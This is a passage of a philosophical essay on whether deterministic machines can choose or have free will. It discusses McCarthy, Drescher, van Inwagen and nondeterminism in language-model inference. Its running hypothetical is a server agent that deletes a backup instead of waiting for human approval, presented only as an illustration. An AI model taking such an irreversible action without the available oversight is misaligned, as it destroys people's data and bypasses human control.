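# Free will in machines that choose: determinism, accountability, social ideals and intelligence

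## What free will, determinism and choice mean

Free will is the control over one's own conduct that a person needs in order to be morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) starts from this deliberately minimal definition, and philosophers disagree about nearly everything one might add to it. Some start from choice instead, as Christian List does in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), which defines free will as a rational agent's capacity to choose one course of action among several. The two definitions pick out much the same thing in a healthy adult, but they may not in a computer program, because a program can select between options even when it is too simple for anyone to blame it for the result.

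In a hypothetical case, a company runs a software agent that looks after its servers. Its programmers have fixed the seed of its random number generator, so the same situation always leads to the same act. When the agent finds a disk full, it lists two options, waiting for a human to approve a fix and deleting an old backup. It scores waiting at 0.4 and deleting at 0.7, so it deletes the backup. If it were restarted from the same state, it would delete the backup again. Waiting was an option in the sense that it was on the list and had a score, but the agent was never going to wait. The computer scientist John McCarthy held that a process of this general kind has a simple form of free will. Others see only a mechanism and would not call what it does a "choice".

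In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing argued that if a brain is a sort of machine, a large enough computer with the right program could behave like a brain. But behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, and the behaviour of a programmed computer is "completely determined". Turing suggested that the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or that people might really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between these possibilities. He did not consider that a machine might be completely determined and still have free will, a possibility central to much of the later debate.

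A week earlier in the same series, Max Newman had warned against saying that a computer "chooses" when its program branches. He said it obeys its instructions only as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe if they lie one way and to Macclesfield if they lie the other. Allan Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, finds the comparison potentially misleading because one can know a train's route in advance, whereas a programmer often cannot predict the course a calculation will take, as Newman went on to admit.

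### Determinism and the positions on it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens next. More exactly, a complete description of the world at one time and a complete statement of the laws together logically entail every truth about what comes later.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability and fate, which people easily confuse with it. A chaotic system can be deterministic and still unpredictable, because a tiny error about its starting point grows until prediction fails. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism could be easy to predict. Fate is the idea that something will happen no matter what anyone does, whereas under determinism what an agent does helps cause the outcome. If the invented agent had scored waiting above deleting, the backup would have survived.

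Compatibilism is the view that an agent can have free will even if determinism is true. Incompatibilism is the view that free will and determinism cannot both be true. Neither view, taken alone, implies that anybody actually has free will. An incompatibilist who also believes that determinism is true is a hard determinist, and concludes that nobody has it. A libertarian is an incompatibilist who believes that we do have free will and that determinism is therefore false. (The political doctrine of the same name has nothing to do with it.)

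Free-will scepticism is the view that nobody has the free will that deserved blame requires, whether or not determinism is true. Caruso, Shaw and Pereboom, in *Free Will Skepticism in Law and Society*, tie this view to what they call basic desert, which means deserving blame or praise just for what one did, apart from any good the blame or praise might do. A sceptic can therefore still favour locking up a dangerous person for protection rather than payback.

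Most people who deny free will today are sceptics of this broader kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), hard determinism has very few defenders left, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism. I would not put much weight on that doubt here, and neither do the sceptics.

Random events at the level of atoms may cancel out before they affect a decision. Even when they do affect one, they give a person no more control than determined events would.

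An older way of setting out the quarrel, which the encyclopedia's entry on compatibilism uses as an illustration, shows where each party gets off. These five statements cannot all be true:

1. At least one person could, on some occasion, have done something different from what she did.
2. Whatever a person does is an event.
3. No event happens without a cause.
4. Whatever has a cause is causally determined.
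5. Nobody whose act is causally determined could have acted otherwise.

Compatibilists reject the fifth statement and hard determinists reject the first. Libertarians reject the third or the fourth, which are the two claims about how nature works. A compatibilist who believes in determinism therefore agrees with the hard determinist about nature. If both had the complete log of the backup agent, with every number in memory at every step, they would accept every line and agree that a rerun would end the same way. They would still disagree about whether the agent could have waited, because they disagree about what "could have" means, and no further measurement would resolve that. Determinism alone doesn't settle whether the agent was free, because the answer also depends on what freedom requires.

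The five statements treat freedom only as a matter of alternative possibilities, meaning that different actions are open to the agent at the time. They leave out sourcehood, which is whether the agent is the origin of its action in the way responsibility requires. Many incompatibilists worry about this at least as much. If conditions in place before a person's birth were enough to produce her act, she seems less like its origin than an intermediate step in the process that led to it.

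Compatibilism is the majority view among philosophers. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their opinions on 100 questions. The PhilPapers results page for the *Free will* question, which 1,758 of them answered, shows that 59.16% accept or lean towards compatibilism, 18.83% libertarianism and 11.21% "no free will". The last option covers both hard determinists and sceptics who have no opinion about determinism. The survey is good evidence that compatibilism is a mainstream position, but no evidence that it is correct. Philosophers who chose compatibilism need not think that determinism is true or that a program could be free.

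### Having it, exercising it, feeling it, believing in it

Much confusion comes from using "free will" for four different things. One is having free will, which means having the capacity, whatever the right account of it is. Another is exercising free will, which means using that capacity on a particular occasion. A surgeon in dreamless sleep has as much free will as she does when awake, but she isn't exercising it.

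The sense of free will is the experience, or at least the internal representation, of having open options and deciding between them. Belief in free will is the general opinion that people have free will, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. A hard determinist reading a menu has the sense without the belief, and a small child presumably has the sense without any opinion about free will.

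List discusses the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, whose definitions imply that a machine could exercise free will without having it. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nothing that obeys physics could have it, including a deterministic machine. But they define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, which they think a suitably built machine can do. They add that such a machine could rightly believe in its own free will. List thinks their condition for having free will is too demanding and replaces it with three of his own: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control.

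The distinction matters for interpreting experiments. A study that weakens people's belief in free will and then measures whether they cheat can provide evidence about the belief's effects, but not about whether it is true. Similarly, the backup agent's two scores represent options, but a further argument is needed to show that the agent experiences choosing, and a different one to show that it has the capacity itself.

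### What "deterministic" means for software

A program is deterministic if the same state and inputs always give the same output. Many current agents are built around a language model, whose state includes its weights, the numbers that are set by training and normally stay fixed while the model runs. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A sampling step then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token.

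A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours high scores. If option i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose the backup agent drew its action this way instead of taking the higher score. With scores of 0.7 and 0.4, it would delete the backup in about 57% of draws at a temperature of 1 and about 95% at 0.1. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, where by convention the program always takes the top score.

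Even at higher temperatures, the draws usually come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. With the seed fixed, the 57% agent would also do the same thing on every rerun. Turing said in 1951 that it is not difficult to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it was built.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a large empirical study in which runs with zero temperature and a fixed seed still produced different results, although many people assume these settings guarantee identical ones. Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. According to a common explanation,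 processor cores working in parallel also finish in an unpredictable order, so the sums vary from run to run.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes that explanation. It attributes the differences mainly to batching, as does *The Token Not Taken* (2026). A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group changes with the load. A different group size can make the software add the same numbers in a different order, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. If two tokens were nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and because each token affects the choice of the next, the two answers may diverge from there. Engineers can prevent this with custom low-level routines, described in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), that give bit-for-bit identical output whatever else is in the batch. The paper also lists causes other than batching,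 such as fast routines whose order of execution varies, and changes to hardware and software over time.

Batching introduces no chance in the philosopher's sense. When a user sends the same prompt twice, the server's total input differs, because each batch also contains other users' requests. The encyclopedia's entry on determinism gives a similar example. Mary looks up one night, sees a bright blue star and decides to stay outside. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine her decision, because the starlight had not yet entered the solar system. Only the past state of a larger region could determine it. Similarly, a language model's run that looks undetermined from the prompt alone may be fully determined once one counts the whole batch.

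A program can be deterministic whether or not the universe is. With a fixed seed and reliable hardware, it would repeat itself even in a world where atoms decay at random. It would not if it drew its random numbers from a supply of radium, as Turing imagined. The backup agent is useful because its programmers have stipulated that it is deterministic. Someone who doubts that human decisions are determined can set that doubt aside and ask only whether determinism rules out a choice.

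### Where the answer matters

In ethics and law, the issue is who is responsible for an act. List points out that judges already distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and do so without asking whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature. If the deleted backup held the only copy of a customer's records, the customer will want to know whether responsibility lies with the agent, its programmers or the company that let it run unattended.

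Several social ideals seem to rest on choice, including giving people what they deserve and leaving them to run their own lives. Critics of scepticism fear that without a belief in moral responsibility, people would behave worse and find less meaning in what they do. Optimistic sceptics reply that morality and personal relationships would survive, but that we would have to give up retribution.

Scientists of the mind are interested in what choosing does for an agent. Economists and historians explain people's behavior by assuming that they have aims and pick among options, and Daniel Dennett has argued that this kind of flexible choice evolved because it helped animals get around in a complicated world. The backup agent could have done the same thing that night by following a single rule, "if the disk is full, delete the oldest backup". The list and the scores would help on a night when the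 oldest backup was the one worth saving.

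## How a deterministic process can choose

The one-rule agent and the agent that scores its options may do the same thing on a given night. People who say a machine can choose usually mean only the scoring agent, because only that agent had an alternative to reject. To defend this view, they must explain in what sense "it could have waited" is true of a machine that was always going to delete the backup.

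In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted to build a program that decides what to do by working out what would follow from each thing it can do. Such a program needs an exact sense of "can", so that it can list its alternatives "without denying that it is a deterministic machine". Free will was therefore a design problem for them as well as a philosophical one.

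### What a part of a system can do

McCarthy and Hayes model the world as connected finite automata. A finite automaton is a device that is always in one of a limited number of states. At each tick of a clock, its state determines the signals it sends, and its state and the signals it receives determine its next state. A person might be one automaton and the room around her another. Given the starting states and any inputs from outside, the rules determine every later state and signal.

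To find out what an automaton p can do within a system, we cut the lines that carry its output and attach free inputs in their place. Then can(p, π, s) is true if, in situation s, some sequence of signals on the cut lines would eventually put the whole system into a state where condition π holds. The result doesn't depend on p's internal workings, which determine the signals it will actually send.

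Their example has three automata with states a₁, a₂ and a₃, which send signals s₁, s₂ and s₃. Whole numbers stand for the states, and all three automata start in state 0. The rules are:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t+1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, and a₃(t) + 1 otherwise
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, and 1 otherwise
- s₂(t) = 1
- s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, and 1 otherwise

At time 0, automaton 1 is in state 0, so it sends 2. Automaton 3 is also in state 0, so it sends 0. Automaton 2 adds these signals to its own state and goes to 0 + 2 + 2×0 = 2. No signal is ever negative, so automaton 2's state can never fall, and it will never be in state 1.

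If we cut the line from automaton 1 and feed in a 1 at time 0 instead of the 2, automaton 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 2×0 = 1.

| Time | Signal automaton 1 sends | State of automaton 2 | Signal fed in at the cut | State of automaton 2 after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 but won't, while automaton 3 can't. If we cut automaton 3's line and leave automaton 1 alone, automaton 1 still sends 2, and automaton 2 goes to state 2 if the free input is 0 and to state 4 if it is 1. Anyone can check this difference from the equations, although neither automaton will ever put automaton 2 in state 1. McCarthy (2000) reused the example and took as a motto "I can, but I won't", which he credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

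The test also applies to the backup agent. If we cut its output line and feed in "wait", the backup survives, so the agent could have kept the backup in the same sense that automaton 1 could have put automaton 2 in state 1. The agent could not have doubled the size of the disk, because no message on that line would do so.

McCarthy and Hayes had a practical reason for thinking that a reasoning program should use this sense of "can". While the program is deciding, it has not yet computed what it will do. If it could consider only the action it will take, it would need its decision before it could start deciding. It therefore has to treat as possible whatever some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

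McCarthy (1979) argues in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that faster computers would not eliminate this ignorance. He imagines robots built inside Life, John Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The robots know the rule and the complete initial state of their world, but they have no general method for computing the future before it arrives, because a robot with such a method could predict its own next act and then do something else. McCarthy only sketches the proof, which he compares with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The argument implies that some ignorance of one's own future is unavoidable even in a fully deterministic world, but not that the future is open.

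Defining "can" is harder when signals also arrive from outside the system. Suppose a light shows red or green and a player has to press the matching button. On a strict reading, the player can't succeed, because no fixed series of presses will match whatever the light does. On a looser reading she can, because a player in her position who watched the light would succeed. McCarthy and Hayes define both versions and say they don't know which is better. They point out that in both versions "can" describes a part's position in the system, not the part itself. The looser reading therefore has the odd implication that a colour-blind player in the same position "can" match the light.

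### Simple deterministic free will

The cut-wire test shows what a part can do, but not how the part uses its alternatives. McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, describes this use by splitting the decision process into two stages. One stage works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action with the most preferred consequences and does it. McCarthy abbreviates this kind of free will to SDFW.

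He writes it in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing situations and the events that turn one situation into another. The expression Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if action a took place in situation s. A theory made only of such expressions branches. It gives the outcome of each action without settling which action occurs. Two formulas then settle it, for an actor with two possible actions a and b:

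Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a, b, s)), s)

Choose(actor, a, b, s) = a if Prefers(actor, Result(a, s), Result(b, s)), and b otherwise

The actor does whatever it chooses. It chooses a if it prefers the result of a to the result of b, and otherwise it chooses b.

McCarthy's example is a man called greedy John. In situation S0, action A1 would lead to S1, where John has $2.0 million, and action A2 would lead to S2, where he has $1.0 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer. From these facts and the two formulas it follows that John does A1. (For brevity McCarthy leaves out the axioms stating that A1 and A2 are the only actions available.)

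John's choice depends partly on the action he rejects. If A2 had led to $3.0 million, the same rule would have made him do A2, and without the line about A2, the theory would give no reason why he does A1. The branching part of the theory does not conflict with the deterministic part, because the two branches are in John's picture of the world, while the world itself follows a single course. McCarthy adds that the situations in such a picture are rough descriptions that the agent uses for deciding, not complete states of the world. John's contain little more than a bank balance.

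Outside observers also picture a deterministic process as having several possible next steps. McCarthy imagines Martians who could calculate a chess program's next move by following the electronics. A person with the program's text could get the same answer by running it on another computer. An ordinary chess player can only rule out the disastrous moves, and may not be able to tell which of two others the program will make. Treating both moves as possible is a reasonable approximation for that player, even though the program can make only one of them.

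SDFW is meant to be minimal. An agent with it need not know that it has choices or be able to talk about them, and the theory doesn't cover praise and blame. McCarthy notes that a probabilistic version of Result would not change SDFW, so adding chance to the outcomes adds no freedom of this kind.

At higher grades of free will, a person may treat her options as a set and act to enlarge it, for example by driving to work instead of cycling so that she has the option of shopping on the way home. McCarthy counts one situation as at least as free as another if every result that a single action could achieve in the second could also be achieved by a single action in the first. In his account, the usual chess program scores its moves one at a time and keeps only the scores. A human player can see that a position is "cramped", meaning that it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and may try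 to cramp the opponent just to limit their options. McCarthy's 2000 paper therefore attributes no free will to a car, a little to a chess program and a lot to a human.

The backup agent has SDFW if it reached its scores of 0.4 and 0.7 by working out what state the disk and the customer's records would be in after each act, and then rating those states. If its programmers simply attached a number to each action, it doesn't qualify, because it compares actions without considering their consequences. McCarthy also described a more general version in which an agent prefers one action to another directly, but he was doubtful about it because he couldn't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

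### Why a table of the same moves does not qualify

A tic-tac-toe program usually works out where each possible move leads. However, the game has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table, and the resulting program would play exactly the same games. McCarthy says that the table program would not have simple deterministic free will (SDFW) because it never considers an alternative, so two programs can make the same moves even though only one of them chooses.

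Ken Thompson built programs that play chess endgames with five or fewer pieces by looking up the move in a table. In 2005, McCarthy thought that tables for more pieces were infeasible and that a program for the full game therefore had to look ahead. From this he conjectured that good chess requires SDFW, an instance of his wider claim that human-level intelligence requires it.

Thompson made his tables by working backwards from finished positions, so a comparison of outcomes did take place, but earlier and in a different program. Similarly, suppose a woman works out on Monday which way she would leave the building in a fire, and on Friday leaves that way without thinking. She has surely made a choice at some point, and McCarthy could most naturally say that she made it on Monday. But then whether a machine chose its move may depend on whether we count the program that built its table as part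 of the machine.

Like the table, habits and reflexes do not exercise free will. In McCarthy's account, much training is meant to replace comparing consequences with an automatic response, because comparing them is often too slow. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye exercises no free will, but one that weighs the danger to its eyes before pushing through a bush would. Daniel Dennett describes the evolution of freedom as a growing power to avoid harms. Both animals avoid a harm in his terms, but only the second meets McCarthy's narrower criterion.

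The criterion concerns an animal's internal process, so watching what the animal usually does isn't enough to apply it. McCarthy thought that almost no animal compares consequences, but he proposed an experiment with apes that might prove him wrong. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off one side of a shelf or the other. The prize hits a baffle and bounces either to the ape or to a rival. With a single baffle, the ape could learn a rule linking the baffle's position to the correct move. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles, each with two settings, for 64 arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, he would conclude that it was following the bounces in its head.

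That conclusion is reasonable, but an ape could also pass without imagining any bounces if the layout allowed a short rule, such as counting how many baffles point left. McCarthy's suggested experiment on frogs would test the mechanism more directly. Suppose that an area of a frog's brain responds to the taste of a fly in its mouth, and responds in the same way, but weakly, when the frog only sees the fly. If a frog facing two flies showed the response for each taste in turn and then consistently took one kind, McCarthy would give up what he called his prejudice against frogs. He presented both experiments as thought experiments, and reported only that Dennett had told him of recent evidence that apes sometimes compare consequences.

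McCarthy also disagreed with Dennett's view that free will depends on complexity. He thought greedy John was about as simple as an agent could be and still have free will. If so, a few lines of code are enough, which many philosophers will take as a sign that his view is wrong. List, for one, denies that a chess computer has free will. McCarthy offered the term "imitation free will" to anyone whose philosophy forbids calling it real. His claim that the tic-tac-toe program that looks ahead differs from the one that reads a table doesn't depend on the name.

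### Choosing as a kind of computation

The computer scientist Gary Drescher contrasts machines that react to a situation by rule with machines that predict and evaluate the results of their actions. McCarthy judged that the "choice system" in Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) corresponds pretty well to SDFW, though Drescher sets it in a more elaborate theory.

In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) described a computer-generated world whose program specifies the starting conditions and how to calculate everything that follows. An agent in that world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It values the fruit and not the fall, so it moves right. It never moves left, because it considered what would happen if it did.

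Drescher says that choosing simply is this computation. He argues that denying that a choice really occurs because the outcome was settled beforehand is like denying that a computer really adds up a list of numbers because the total was settled beforehand.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that a settled outcome makes a process unreal. It is less effective against someone who thinks that choosing differs from adding in this respect. People suppose that a choice, unlike a sum, could come out in two ways, and incompatibilists hold that they are right to require this. Comparing choice with addition assumes that incompatibilists are wrong.

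Drescher's argument against fatalism is stronger. An agent that saw no point in considering the cliff would reach the fruit less often than one that considered it. *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that philosophers generally agree the fatalist makes a mistake in reasoning. Even if it is true now that the agent will move right, it does not follow that the agent must move right.

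Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and decision theory, has tried to explain the word "could" by describing how a simple planning program works. The programmer gives the planner a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. The planner marks the starting state as reachable, then marks every state that some action would produce from a reachable state, and continues until it has marked the goal. If one action leads from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, a planner that starts with San Jose marks Berkeley as reachable, whether or not anybody ever goes there.

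On Yudkowsky's account, "I could go to Berkeley" means that the planner has marked going to Berkeley as reachable. The planner has to treat its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. A person with no wish to die could jump off a cliff, in the sense that jumping is one of her basic actions and her search can follow it to its result. It may also be physically impossible that she will jump, given what her brain does with that result. Both statements are true, and Yudkowsky thinks people find determinism threatening because they take it to contradict the first. They hear "the world is deterministic" as "every action except one is blocked", and a planner would cross off a blocked action before comparing any options.

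Readers objected that "reachable" means "able to be reached", so the explanation assumes the idea it was supposed to explain. Yudkowsky answered that the planner would run the same way if the mark were a nonsense word. This partly meets the objection, since the rules for placing the mark never mention possibility. But the rules do require a model of what would happen if the planner took an action it may never take. McCarthy's Result and the cut wire also depend on a "what would happen if".

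### Where to make the cut

The result of a cut-wire test depends on where we cut. McCarthy and Hayes apply the test to a man. If we cut where his joints move, we can ask whether he would fit through a hole, but we also have to say that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut where the nerve signals enter his muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can't jump over the building. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright.

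They then imagine a cut further in, between an "organ of will" that makes decisions and the rest of the brain, which receives those decisions and holds all his factual knowledge. At this cut he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it, but we would still say he could dial those particular digits. Even this cut doesn't account for someone who says "I cannot go without saying goodbye" because leaving that way would hurt a child's feelings.

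One could continue this way until a man can do only what he actually does. McCarthy and Hayes call this last sense of "can" superfluous, since we already have the word "does". They conclude that no single cut is correct and that we use several, sometimes in one sentence. McCarthy later gave the everyday example of someone who says he could do something but "really can't" because of the consequences.

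This seems right about the word "can", but it leaves the question of freedom more open than McCarthy and Hayes suggest. A man with a severe phobia can pick up a spider if we cut at the muscles, but perhaps not if we cut at the point where his fear takes over. Both answers are correct for their cuts, but the test doesn't determine which cut matters when we decide whether to blame him for leaving the spider in the baby's cot.

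The answers also depend on how we divide the world into parts. McCarthy and Hayes imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a number of people, while the other groups all the heads into one automaton and all the bodies into another. The second Martian's division has no part corresponding to Mary, so he can't ask whether she could have left early.

The first Martian can reasonably answer that Mary's head interacts far more closely with her body than with the other heads, and that when the meeting ends the heads will stop interacting with one another but will go on interacting with their bodies. McCarthy and Hayes support this with a counting argument. An automaton with k states can be treated as two smaller automata by arranging its states in a grid of m rows and n columns, with the rows as the states of one and the columns as the states of the other. Usually the two parts would have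 to exchange many different signals for the whole to work as before. Only a few automata divide into parts that need to exchange little, and one that does is very unlikely to divide as neatly in a second, unrelated way. McCarthy and Hayes infer that our division of the world into people and things almost certainly has a unique and objective status, and that facts about what people can do have the same status.

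They don't work out the count in detail, and a count over all possible automata may not apply to the actual world, which wasn't picked at random. Still, the argument makes it hard to dismiss "Mary could have left" as just a way of speaking. It supports a boundary between Mary and the room much better than one inside Mary, so it helps less with the phobia case, which depends on a boundary inside the man.

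McCarthy himself later said, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, that the 1969 paper had missed the fact that one can't always translate a sentence with "can" into a single statement about the world. Such a sentence may have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory. Suppose a theory makes u depend on x, y and z, with u = 3 when all three are 1 and u = 5 when x is 2 and the others are 1. Within the theory, "if x were 2, u would be 5" is true because we change x and leave y and z alone. In the real world, someone might object that if x were 2, y would have been different too.

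He compares two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. After watching a film, they agree that the pupil would have stayed up if he had bent his knees. They share a theory of skiing in which one can change the bend of the knees alone, so they don't need to imagine an entire alternative universe.

McCarthy similarly defines a free action within a theory where agents do what they believe will advance their goals. An act is free if changing the agent's belief from "I should do X now" to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it. Whether an act meets this definition is a technical question, so people can agree on the answer even while they disagree about whether to accept the theory. By this definition, the backup agent deleted the backup freely if we are willing to describe it as having beliefs and goals.

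### Whether an imagined output is an available one

An incompatibilist can accept all of this and still disagree. The contested question, as Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) describe it, is how to interpret the alternatives. For the incompatibilist, an output that someone else has to supply doesn't count as an alternative. In the three-automaton example, automaton 1 is in state 0, and its rule for state 0 is to send 2, so it never sends the 1 that would put automaton 2 in state 1. Whoever cut the wire sends that 1. The test shows what would happen if a different signal came from that place, which seems to be a fact about the wiring rather than about any power automaton 1 has.

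A broken thermostat illustrates the complaint. Its contacts are soldered shut, so it always signals for heat. By the cut-wire test it can still turn the heating off, because an "off" signal on its output line would turn the heating off. We can avoid this result by moving the cut inside the thermostat, before the soldered contacts. But the incompatibilist will then ask why, if the solder takes away the thermostat's ability, the rule "in state 0, send 2" doesn't take away automaton 1's.

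The most direct reply in McCarthy's papers is that an agent needs the wide sense of "can" to decide at all. A program that ruled out every action it wasn't going to take would have no alternatives left to compare. McCarthy also shows in logic that "can" and "won't" are consistent. If an action is possible in a situation, the agent can reach its result. If that result is worse than another it can reach, the agent won't do the action. It can still reach the worse result, and would have had no reason to reject it otherwise.

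He also thinks the incompatibilist is looking for the wrong thing. East Germany, he remarks, deprived its citizens of choices, not of the sort of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. A citizen who wanted to travel west and could not was unfree whether or not her brain was deterministic. The solder similarly keeps the thermostat from responding to the room's temperature. The rule in automaton 1 is how the automaton works, so it does not constrain the automaton in this way.

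These replies strongly support the point McCarthy cared about most, that a deterministic agent isn't confused when it compares alternatives and that its alternatives aren't fictions. They are weaker on whether the agent deserves blame. The East German example shows that outside obstacles take away one important freedom, but not that this is the only freedom worth having. McCarthy says he leaves out the part of free will that concerns credit and blame, so the incompatibilist can accept his sense of "can" and still claim that responsibility needs another.

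The usual argument for that claim, the consequence argument, is that nobody has any say over the distant past or the laws of nature, so nobody has any say over what follows from them. In reply, Drescher considers a property that the universe may have had a billion years ago, that its state then would lead, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being up now. The past had that property if he raises his hand and lacked it if he doesn't. He can't change the past or cause it to be different, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about that property as about his hand. Most people would sooner say that he has no choice about either, and Drescher admits that he is appealing to intuition. He says a convincing case would need a theory of what "would be the case if" means for an agent that is choosing, and he doesn't present one.

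The difficulty is sharpest for programs. A deterministic program's output follows logically from its code and inputs, so supposing that the backup agent's program outputs "wait" on that night is a contradiction, like supposing that 7 + 5 is 13. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call such suppositions counterpossibles, and argue that a good theory of decision for agents that are part of their own environment has to make sense of them. They discuss two attempts, one that uses diagrams of what depends on what and another that searches for proofs.

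Cutting the wire avoids the contradiction because it replaces the signal without changing the program's logic. But suppose the company runs the same program, from the same state, on two servers. If we cut the wire on one server and feed in "wait", the other server still deletes its backup. If the program itself chose to wait, however, both backups should survive. An agent that cares about both backups needs to know what would happen if the program chose to wait, and we can't find that out by cutting the wire on one server.

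## Whether a determined agent could have done otherwise

McCarthy's "can" is enough for a program that has to plan, but incompatibilists usually ask about the "could" we use when we blame somebody because he could have acted differently. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares a person making a decision to a traveller hesitating at a fork in a road. Having free will means being able, at least sometimes, to take more than one fork. His consequence argument, one of the most influential arguments for incompatibilism, concludes that nobody has this ability if determinism is true.

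### The consequence argument

The argument first appeared in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975). Instead of saying that a man could have reached Chicago by midnight, van Inwagen says that the man could have rendered false the proposition that he did not reach Chicago by midnight. This odd phrasing lets us ask what someone can do about a law of physics or a statement about the distant past, which would be hard to ask in ordinary words.

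His example is a judge who could have stopped an execution by raising his right hand at a certain time, T. The judge thought about it calmly, under no pressure and in good health, and kept his hand down. The backup agent can take the judge's place if we suppose that the whole physical world is deterministic. Let T be the moment when it sends the command to delete, and P the complete state of the world at T. Let P₀ be the complete state of the world at some time before anyone wrote the agent's code, and L all the laws of physics joined into one statement. The argument then runs:

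1. If determinism is true, P₀ and L together entail P.
2. If the agent had waited at T, P would be false.
3. If 2 is true, then if the agent could have waited, it could have rendered P false.
4. If the agent could have rendered P false, and P₀ and L together entail P, then it could have rendered the conjunction of P₀ and L false.
5. If the agent could have rendered that conjunction false, it could have rendered L false.
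6. The agent could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, the agent could not have waited.

The first premise follows from the definition of determinism. The second is true because P describes a world in which the command to delete goes out, and the third because waiting would have been enough to make P false. The fourth rests on the logical rule that if one statement entails another, whatever makes the second false makes the first false too.

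To support the fifth premise, van Inwagen joins two statements, that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska. He can make the joint statement false only by visiting Alaska, because he cannot change the Armada's defeat. Similarly, if P₀ concerns a time before the agent existed, the agent could make "P₀ and L" false only by making L false.

He defends the sixth with a story about a physicist. Suppose nothing ever travels faster than light, but the physicist has proved that he could build an accelerator that would send protons at twice that speed. He and his colleagues decide not to build it because it would cost too much. Then "nothing travels faster than light" is true, but it isn't a law, because somebody could have made it false and a law is a statement that nobody is able to make false.

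A shorter version for software would replace L with the program and P₀ with the program's starting memory and inputs. That version wouldn't depend on physics, but its sixth premise would be much weaker. "The agent takes the option with the higher score" isn't a law of physics, and a programmer could have falsified it with one edit. The agent can't edit its own code, but the two sides dispute whether it could nevertheless have waited. Van Inwagen excludes laws about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents from L, and allows that a determinism based on such laws might be compatible with free will. An incompatibilist is therefore better off keeping the original version, which covers the agent because its processor obeys physics like everything else.

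Some critics think the argument uses "could" in two senses. *Discussion of Peter Van Inwagen's "the incompatibility of free will and determinism"* compares it with a bad argument about Abraham Lincoln. If Lincoln was honest, he couldn't have pocketed the penny. But he could have pocketed it, since he wasn't paralysed and the penny was within reach. Therefore Lincoln wasn't honest. The first "could" concerns whether pocketing the penny is consistent with Lincoln's honesty, and the second whether he had the power to do it. On this view, determinism shows that waiting is inconsistent with the past and the laws of nature, but not that the agent lacked the power to wait.

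Van Inwagen would answer that all his premises are about power. He doesn't define "can", and he treats the premises as facts that any good definition has to respect, so a definition that makes one of them false is a bad one. David Lewis, in *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”*, dated January 2001, calls it a "Moorean fact" that we often have a choice, meaning that we know it better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. Each treats as evidence what the other thinks has to be proved, so the compatibilist needs an account of ability that is plausible independently of the conclusion it supports.

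### If the agent had chosen otherwise

The oldest such account is the conditional analysis, on which "she could have done otherwise" means "she would have done otherwise if she had chosen to." This fits many ordinary cases. A woman who stays at home because she prefers to could have gone out, since she would have gone out if she had chosen to. If she had been locked in, she couldn't have gone out, since she would have stayed inside whatever she chose.

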